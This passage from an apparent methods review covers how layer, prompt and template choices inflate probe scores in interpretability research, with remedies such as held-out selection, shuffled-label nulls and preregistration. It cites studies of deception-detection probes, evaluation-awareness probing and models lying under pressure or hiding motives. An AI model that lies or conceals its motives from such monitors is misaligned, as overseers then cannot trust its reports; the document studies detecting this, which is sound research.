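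The 0.6% for the token rule has a similar limit. For a short training statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", about ten tokens long, "the first 5" and "all but the last 5" pick out nearly the same tokens. The five rules also don't cover the choice between the last token and the word that names the concept, which changed Zou and colleagues' TruthfulQA accuracy by several points.

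The options included can also inflate a choice's share of the variance. In Bell and colleagues' analysis, the dataset had a main effect of 0.83, probably because of one dataset, Tiny ImageNet, on which none of the networks they kept got more than 1% of the test images right. Seven of the 57 prompt pairs in the deception study are controls that target behaviours such as joking and role-play. If the sweep included them, some of the prompt's share comes from probes that nobody would use to detect deception. The number of prompts is a smaller concern, because with 2,000 unrelated scores, a choice with 57 options would account for about 3% of the variance by chance.

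A researcher can avoid much of this confusion by reporting the average score for each option next to the variance shares. In the invented table, layer 25's average score is 0.02 higher than layer 20's whether or not layer 5 is included.

### One dataset, seventy teams

A multiverse contains only the options that somebody thought to list. Another approach is to give many teams the same data and let each analyse them as it sees fit. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues did this in 2020 with brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. According to a later paper that reuses the results, *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, 70 teams received the raw scans and, optionally, a version with the first processing steps already done. Each team tested the same nine yes-or-no hypotheses about whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly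 related to some feature of the task.

*Successful reproduction of a large EEG study across software packages* also notes that the teams' results varied. The teams had identical scans, so the variation came from the analysis. Short and colleagues attribute such variation, in this study and similar ones, to teams making different but defensible decisions, not to errors.

Listing analysts' decisions afterwards doesn't always explain why their results differ. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) review two social science studies in *ForkSCOPE*. In one, 29 teams estimated whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Their odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ran from 0.89 to 2.93. In the other, by Breznau and colleagues, the decisions that the organisers identified explained 2.6% of the variance in results and left 95.2% unexplained. Balaji and colleagues argue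 that a fixed list of options can understate uncertainty because it leaves out choices that nobody anticipated.

The four choices in the deception study explain a much larger share of the variance, 76% on Gemma, but that variance comes only from varying those choices. Every probe was a logistic regression, and every training reply was a statement the researchers supplied. Decisions like these, which were the same for all 2,000 probes, add nothing to the variance, however much they affect the results.

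### What a wide spread means for the headline figure

In the invented table, a researcher could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.82, but the median across the eight settings is 0.61 and two settings are no better than guessing. The 0.82 describes prompt A at layer 25 and is weak evidence of how well the model separates the classes in general. A fair report would include the 0.82, how the researcher picked that setting, the median and range over the grid, and which choice changed the score most. Steegen et al. suggest averaging the $p$-values in a multiverse, which gives the $p$-value of a hypothetical study that picks its options at random. By the same logic, the mean AUROC of 0.65 is the score to expect from a researcher who picks one of these eight settings at random.

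These summaries also depend on the grid. Without layer 5, the median rises from 0.61 to 0.70. Short and colleagues warn against treating a result as more likely to be correct because it occurs often in the multiverse. Here, a result can occur often because neighbouring layers and similar prompts produce near-copies of it. In the deception study, the scores from six of the 16 types, including evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had an average correlation of 0.85, so agreement among those six probes is much weaker evidence than agreement among six unrelated ones. A median is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the options it covers.

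Natarajan and colleagues' average AUROC over the ten evaluation datasets depended on how they chose the prompts. It was 0.689 with the default prompts, 0.721 with the prompts that did best on validation data, and 0.797 when they picked the best deception type for each dataset after seeing its scores. They describe the last figure as a ceiling, and it includes some luck because they selected on test scores.

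Luck doesn't explain all of the gain. The type that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% for a random pick. The paper also tested whether someone who knows the type of deception in advance could choose the right probe, using new scenarios written for each type. The matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 types and beat the default probe for 12. This is reasonable evidence that targeting helps, but it doesn't show that someone choosing a probe in advance would get the full gain of 0.108.

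The evaluation data made a bigger difference than any of these choices. The default probe scored 0.984 on the game of convincing a user but 0.374, worse than guessing, on one set of MASK examples, in which the model is pressured to lie about facts it knows. A grid used to support a general claim about deception should also vary the evaluation dataset.

How much a wide spread of scores across settings matters depends on the claim. A working detector needs only one good setting, tested on fresh data. The claim that a model represents honesty as a direction needs more evidence, because a researcher with different defaults might have concluded the opposite. In such cases, Steegen et al. advise working to "deflate the multiverse" through better measurement and through theory that rules out some options. For example, if a probe's predictions reverse on negated statements, a researcher has a reason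 to drop its layer that is unrelated to the reported score. Steegen et al. recommend reserving judgement when no such reason exists.

Comparisons between methods also need to cover many combinations of settings. Bell and colleagues compared two ways of training a network, Adam and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, by computing the difference in test accuracy at each combination of settings. Gradient descent was more accurate over a wide range of learning rates and Adam was more accurate outside it. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference. Had they tested only one learning rate, they could have found either method better, depending on the rate. A comparison between LAT and a trained probe could likewise report the difference at every combination of layer, token position and template, and the share of combinations at which each method does better.

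## Fixing the analysis before seeing the result

A researcher who has run a large grid of settings has to choose which score to report, and that score is trustworthy only if the choice didn't depend on the test data. Remedies range from setting aside a few hundred labelled examples, which takes little effort, to publishing a dated plan before the first run.

### Separate data for choosing and reporting

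The simplest remedy is to choose the setting on one set of labelled examples and report its score on another. Setting aside 250 of 1,000 questions for selection makes the reported score slightly less precise, raising the standard error of a 75% accuracy from 1.4 percentage points to 1.6. But choosing with 250 questions is far more reliable than choosing with 25. If errors are independent, a layer that is 75% accurate outscores one that is 70% accurate about 89% of the time on 250 questions.

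The split has to keep related examples together. A random split of TruthfulQA's answers would put answers to the same question on both sides, so a layer that happened to suit that question would score well in both selection and testing.

A score picked on the test set can still serve as an upper limit. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, used one this way when testing whether a digit from a maths question is still present in the activation at the end of the prompt. A probe that compared prompts differing only in that digit could read it 79% to 96% of the time. An ordinary probe, which takes one prompt at a time, reached at most 52%. Merin states that the ordinary probe's best layer was picked on the test set.

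A test set also becomes less useful for confirming hypotheses once its results are known. *Before the Choice* (2026) studies whether models represent a choice before they make it. The researchers froze their predictors and thresholds, then ran the locked test set once. Three contrasts failed on its 293 usable pairs, and they recorded the hypothesis as not met. Later analyses suggested a narrower hypothesis, but these used development data, and part of the evidence came from only 26 groups of prompts. The paper labels these analyses exploratory and says that confirming the new hypothesis would require a fresh test set, which nobody has built.

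### Choosing on a different dataset or concept

A selection set from the same source as the test set can't reveal that a layer works only on that source. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a stricter procedure. The researchers trained a probe at each of a model's 80 layers on each of six datasets, 480 in total. For each training dataset, they kept the probe with the highest AUROC on one particular dataset, then ran the validation tests only on those six probes.

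A researcher could go further and choose the layer for a morality vector using sentiment labels, so that no morality score could influence the choice. But the two concepts may be readable at different layers, as facts and sums were in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In that case, the morality score comes out too low. Sadeghi and Becker's scores would have dropped very little with this method, because one fixed layer per model was close to the best for both truth and sentiment. A high score at a layer chosen this way is therefore strong evidence, but a low score may only mean that the layer was wrong.

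### Repeating the search where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found voxels that significantly predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on an untrained BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. At every layer, they then correlated each principal component with whether the review was positive. Some of these correlations reached $p < 0.05$, and a simple probe also did better than guessing.

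They deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests and don't expect the correlations to survive one, so this example mostly shows what a careless search can produce. In a second, more troubling experiment, they trained probes for the same task on 1,000 sentences, using the real BERT and 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the real model did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. A random network still passes on information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" indicate the sentiment. BERT may still represent sentiment, but this probe score is no evidence that it learned to do so in training.

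Some findings hold up under the control. At labeling parts of speech, the middle layers of the real BERT still beat the random copies. The researchers also probed the small language model Pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of named places. The model's input embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before the first layer, already gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Adding random layers on top lowered this to about 0.38, and the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

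Their test compares one layer with the same layer in the random copies. A researcher who has searched many settings needs to compare best scores instead:

1. Run the whole search on the real data, with every template, token position and layer and the choice of sign, and record the best score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Break the link under test, either by shuffling the labels or by giving the model random weights.
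3. Run exactly the same search again and record its best score, $T_{\text{null}}$, even if it comes from a different layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If there is no effect to find, the real run is the same kind of run as the other $B$, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$. It would rank first among 100 runs by chance only 1% of the time, however many settings each run searched.

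Suppose the best of 40 layers ranks 62 of 100 pairs correctly. A single layer at chance would do that well about 1% of the time, but the best of 40 independent layers at chance would do so 34% of the time. The figure for real layers is somewhere in between, and we can estimate it from the shuffled runs. If 12 of 99 shuffled runs reach 62 or more, $\hat p$ is 0.13, so the result is not significant, although the 1% figure made it look so.

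Shuffling labels takes little compute because the researcher can reuse the stored activations. Even 20 runs are enough in principle to get below 0.05, since the smallest possible $\hat p$ is then 1/21, or 0.048. The shuffling must preserve the structure of the data. For matched pairs, a coin flip should decide which member counts as positive. For TruthfulQA, the labels should move only among the answers to the same question.

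Shuffled labels test whether the scores have any link to the labels. Random weights test whether training contributed to that link, so they can catch a vector that tracks only vocabulary or text length. Neither control would catch a feature the model has learned that only correlates with the label, such as whether a city and a country belong together. *The Dead Salmons* also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible control, but this is useless for LAT because rotating every activation in the same way also rotates the reading vector, leaving every score unchanged.

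Taking the best score over layers can distort the comparison if layers differ in what they would score by chance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found this in *From Plato to Aristotle*, a study of whether different AI models come to represent the world alike. CKA, a common measure of similarity between two models, has a higher chance level in layers whose activations vary in more directions. When a researcher shuffles the data and takes the maximum over layers, the layer with the highest chance level sets the threshold, even if the best real score comes from another layer. For the LLaMA-1 family, correcting the scores in this way changed the correlation between similarity and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. That family had only three sizes, so neither correlation means much alone, but the reversal came entirely from the correction. AUROC largely avoids the problem because its chance level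 is 0.5 at every layer.

Sometimes the control has to keep the suspected confound and remove only the concept. Merin wanted to know whether a model had computed a sum or its activations just contained a mixture of the two numbers. Shuffling the labels would have removed the mixture too. So he built 420 synthetic datasets that contained copies and mixtures of the inputs but no sum, and ran his test on them. The highest score was 0.19, so he set the threshold at 0.30. None of 420 fresh datasets passed it, and in a later check with small models one of 270 did.

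### Publishing the whole curve

A search over layers scores every layer, so publishing all the scores takes no extra computation. The most useful figure would mark the layer that the selection data picked and draw a horizontal line at the 95th percentile of the best scores from the shuffled runs. Any layer above the line is significant even after allowing for the search. Readers can see whether the chosen layer is on a broad plateau or a spike one layer wide, and can apply a different selection rule if they distrust the original.

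A second line for a harder test set, such as negated statements, would expose the kind of reversal that Poulis and colleagues found.

Reporting the full set of results also lets readers see when a criterion has stopped making sense. Sadeghi and Becker counted a steering direction as better than the plain difference of averages if its effect was at least 1.1 times as large. At two depths, the difference of averages did not steer the model in the intended direction at all, so almost any direction would have met the criterion. They didn't count those depths as successes, and because they report the effects for each depth, readers can check that decision. But plotting the results for every depth doesn't remove the selection bias if the abstract still quotes the peak.

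### Preregistration and its critics

The strictest remedy is to write down the analysis before running it. Van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed this for language research. Researchers enter their hypotheses, data splits, parameter settings and planned analysis on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which time-stamps the plan. They can change the plan later if the final paper lists and explains the changes. For a reading vector, the parameter settings would include the template, token position and layer.

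In 2021 they found only four papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, that mentioned preregistration. They also recommended registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study whatever it finds. Negative results, such as finding no detectable honesty direction in a model, would then still be published.

Gelman and Loken doubted that preregistration would suit most of their own work, because they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses before looking at the data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues answer that researchers can explore first and then preregister a replication on new data. They admit that plans have gaps, that preregistration doesn't supply a theory, and that a dishonest researcher can "preregister" a study that has already been run.

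*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the arguments for and against preregistration as a dialogue. One objection is that researchers can still write their hypotheses after seeing the results. Another is that preregistration may bias the field towards confirming hypotheses over exploration.

The first objection is more serious for reading vectors than for psychology. Psychologists have to recruit participants, which takes time and leaves records, but anyone with an open-weight model can run the whole experiment in an afternoon and register a plan after seeing the result. A time stamp is most convincing when the data couldn't have existed earlier, for example when the plan is for a model that its developer hasn't released or a test set that another group holds.

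The second objection is much weaker if researchers preregister a multiverse analysis. They can list three templates, two token positions and 32 layers, commit to running all 192 combinations, and specify the summary statistic, such as the median, and the shuffled-label test. They don't have to guess the right setting, because the plan includes the exploration. It won't cover options that nobody thought of, but researchers can still pursue a surprise as long as they label it exploratory.

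### What registered studies of probes look like

By late 2026, several groups had preregistered studies of probes or of directions in activations, but they used the word for records of very different strength. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) used the Open Science Framework, an outside registry. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), on sign errors in mathematics, used commits in a version-control system. For each model, the researchers fixed the data split, the layers, the recipe for the direction, six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each prediction before computing any result on held-out data. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), which studies networks of language models rather than probes, "pre-registered" means a local file with a recorded time and a hash, a fingerprint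 of the file's contents. A hash can show that a file hasn't changed, but it proves the date only if someone else received the hash at the time.

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) comes closest of these to a preregistered reading-vector study. To test whether the model's ratings match its internal representations, Wu and Shi gave Gemma 4 12B a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is committing insurance fraud. The model then rated how far the doctor acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm. At the token just before each rating, a linear probe read the same motive from the activations. Wu and Shi registered two studies on AsPredicted.

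They put both measures on a scale where 0 corresponds to texts that state the opposite motive and 1 to texts that state the motive. When the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic or to the authorities, the ratings for duty and concern for others were about 0.5 to 0.7 higher than the probe readings. They found no significant difference for the two selfish or hostile motives.

Registration strengthened Wu and Shi's results less than it appears to. They fixed the layers and the decision rule after a pilot, then ran the confirmatory study with 200 new simulated respondents per condition. But the story, the probe's training texts and the model stayed the same, and the results matched the pilot to within 0.02 everywhere. They report that the respondents' details contribute little variation and that the reading is deterministic, so the confirmatory run could hardly have failed. A confirmatory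 study of a language model needs new stimuli, because new simulated respondents don't provide new data the way new people do in a psychology study.

Their rule for "no difference" is also too easy to satisfy. They conclude that the model reports what it represents if the interval for the difference includes zero, which is more likely in a noisier experiment. For the wish to harm, the estimated differences were −0.12 and −0.15, both in the direction expected if the model were hiding the motive. A better rule would set a limit on how large a difference counts as negligible and require the whole interval to fall within that limit.

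Other registered studies had failed predictions that would have been easy to hide. *Not One Belief* (2026) used a frozen probe for whether a model's answer is correct. The first prediction was that, after a user's misleading argument, the probe would forecast the correctness of the next answer better than the model's stated confidence would. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero. The second prediction was that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell by 0.17. The paper reports both failures and calls almost everything else exploratory.

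*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports predicted score ranges for 12 tasks, set before any model was run. All 12 results were above their predicted ranges. The paper marks six predictions as falsified, including those for two tasks meant as negative controls, and six as "partially confirmed (slightly above)". One task in the partially confirmed group scored 0.112 against a predicted maximum of 0.05. An analysis plan should therefore define what counts as falsified or partially confirmed, as well as the predictions themselves.

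Shi and colleagues give the fullest account, with an appendix table that lists every preregistered prediction and its outcome and prints the failures in bold. In a small mathematical model that met their theorem's assumptions, all nine main tests confirmed the predictions. In image networks that did not meet those assumptions, several predictions failed. One was that a single increasing function would account for much of the difference between two networks' distances. The plan counted a share below 0.2 as falsifying this prediction, and the measured share was 0.147. They did not run one planned test because every version of the estimator it needed had failed a preliminary check.

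The same appendix lists 12 sets of deviations and seven errors in the design. For example, the researchers looked at early results before fixing the tolerances for one experiment, and one prediction relied on a premise that, according to the same document, they expected to fail. The list lets readers see which results came from tests that the predictions could have failed, which they couldn't tell from a paper that reported only the confirmed predictions.

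Researchers can also rank their commitments by when they made them, instead of calling a whole study preregistered. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), the researchers locked the main predictions on 20 July 2026. They fixed some details of the tests five days later, after seeing the measured values but before comparing them, and they give those details a lower status.

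### Fixing the rule when the layer is unknown

A common objection to all this is that nobody can know the right layer for a new model in advance. That is true, but a plan can fix the procedure for finding the layer. Wu and Shi did this by admitting a layer only if it passed three checks:

- The probe separates texts about the motive from the others with an AUROC of at least 0.8, on events it has not seen.
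- An irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that the doctor acted on a Tuesday afternoon, moves the reading by less than 0.2.
- For the wish to harm, a sentence denying the motive gives a reading below 0.5.

They recorded every third layer and averaged the readings over all the admitted layers, so the result did not depend on a single layer that scored well by chance. Layers 33 to 45 of 48 passed for concern for others, and layers 15 and 18 also passed for duty. In the version of the model without instruction tuning, no layer passed for two of the four motives. A rule that can reject every layer is better than one that always selects one, because it allows the search to fail.

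A fixed rule for choosing layers can still fail on a new model. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, the researchers developed their rule on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. On the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, it selected only layer 62 of 64, where the two methods being compared gave equal results. The researchers wrote a new rule using that model's development data before running its test, kept the old file, and reported results under the other rule wherever it selected any layers. This repair is reasonable, but the new rule admitted only layers where one method was already ahead on the development data. The paper therefore limits its claim for these models to whether that advantage survives when the agents give in.

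The *Weber's Law* study planned to choose its layer by a probe's $R^2$, but the $R^2$ was 1.0 at every layer because the probe had 4,096 dimensions and was fitted to only 26 data points. A rule for choosing the layer in advance therefore needs enough data to tell layers apart, a tie-break and a fallback.

### A one-page plan for a morality vector

The table sketches a plan for testing whether one open-weight chat model has a direction that separates acceptable actions from wrong ones. The numbers are reasonable defaults, but others would be defensible.

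| Item | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | The exact model release, and every earlier result the researcher has seen from it on similar material |
| Data | 1,000 new scenarios, each with an acceptable and a wrong ending ("Ana found a wallet and returned it" or "kept it"), plus negated versions ("did not keep it" or "did not return it") |
| Split | By scenario: 200 to extract the vector, 300 to choose the layer, 500 to test once |
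| Templates | Three questions, asking how "acceptable", "right" or "moral" the action is, and one nonsense sentence as a baseline |
| Token position | The last token of the template, checked by printing it for ten prompts |
| Vector | First principal component of the differences between plain endings, with every other difference flipped, and the sign set on the selection scenarios |
| Layer rule | For each template, admit layers that rank at least 65% of plain and 65% of negated selection pairs correctly. Use the middle of the longest run of admitted layers, taking the earlier of two middle layers and the later of two equal runs. A template with no admitted layer scores 50% |
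| Metric | Share of test pairs ranked correctly, for plain and negated pairs separately. The headline is the median over the three questions, with a 95% interval from resampling scenarios |
| Null controls | The whole procedure on 20 copies with random weights but the original embeddings, reading a copy with no admitted layer at the trained model's layer, and 999 runs with labels flipped at random by scenario, to draw the line on the layer curve |
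| Positive control | 100 extra pairs that state outright whether the action was wrong. Below 90% accuracy, the test is unscorable |
| Success | The interval is above 60% for both plain and negated pairs, and the score beats all 20 random copies on both |
| Failure | The interval is below 60% for either kind of pair, or any random copy does at least as well on either |
| Otherwise | The result is unclear, and the researcher makes no claim |
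| Publication | The plan goes on a public registry before the first run. The paper includes every layer curve and every change to the plan, with dates |

The negated pairs are the most important part of the data, because a vector that responds only to words such as "returned" and "kept" would rank the plain pairs correctly but the negated ones backwards. Including negated pairs in the layer rule excludes layers like the early ones in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the need for a minimum depth. A layer is unlikely to pass by chance, because 65% accuracy on 300 pairs is about five standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

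With 500 test pairs, the confidence interval for one template's accuracy extends about four points either way. An accuracy of 65% would pass the 60% threshold, 55% would fail, and anything within about four points of 60% would be inconclusive. The nonsense template does not affect whether the vector passes. If it does as well as the questions, the wording of the question matters less than expected, but the vector may still be sound.

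The plan takes little compute. It uses 16,000 short prompts for the main data and another 16,000 for each of the 20 random copies, and the model generates no text.

A failure under this plan would show only that this recipe didn't find a concept of morality, not that the model lacks one. Merin's ordinary probes, when trained on a few dozen kinds of question, read the digit at most 27% of the time, even though it was demonstrably present. The positive control checks that the recipe can at least detect a stated judgement, but it can't show that a better template or a trained probe would also have found nothing.
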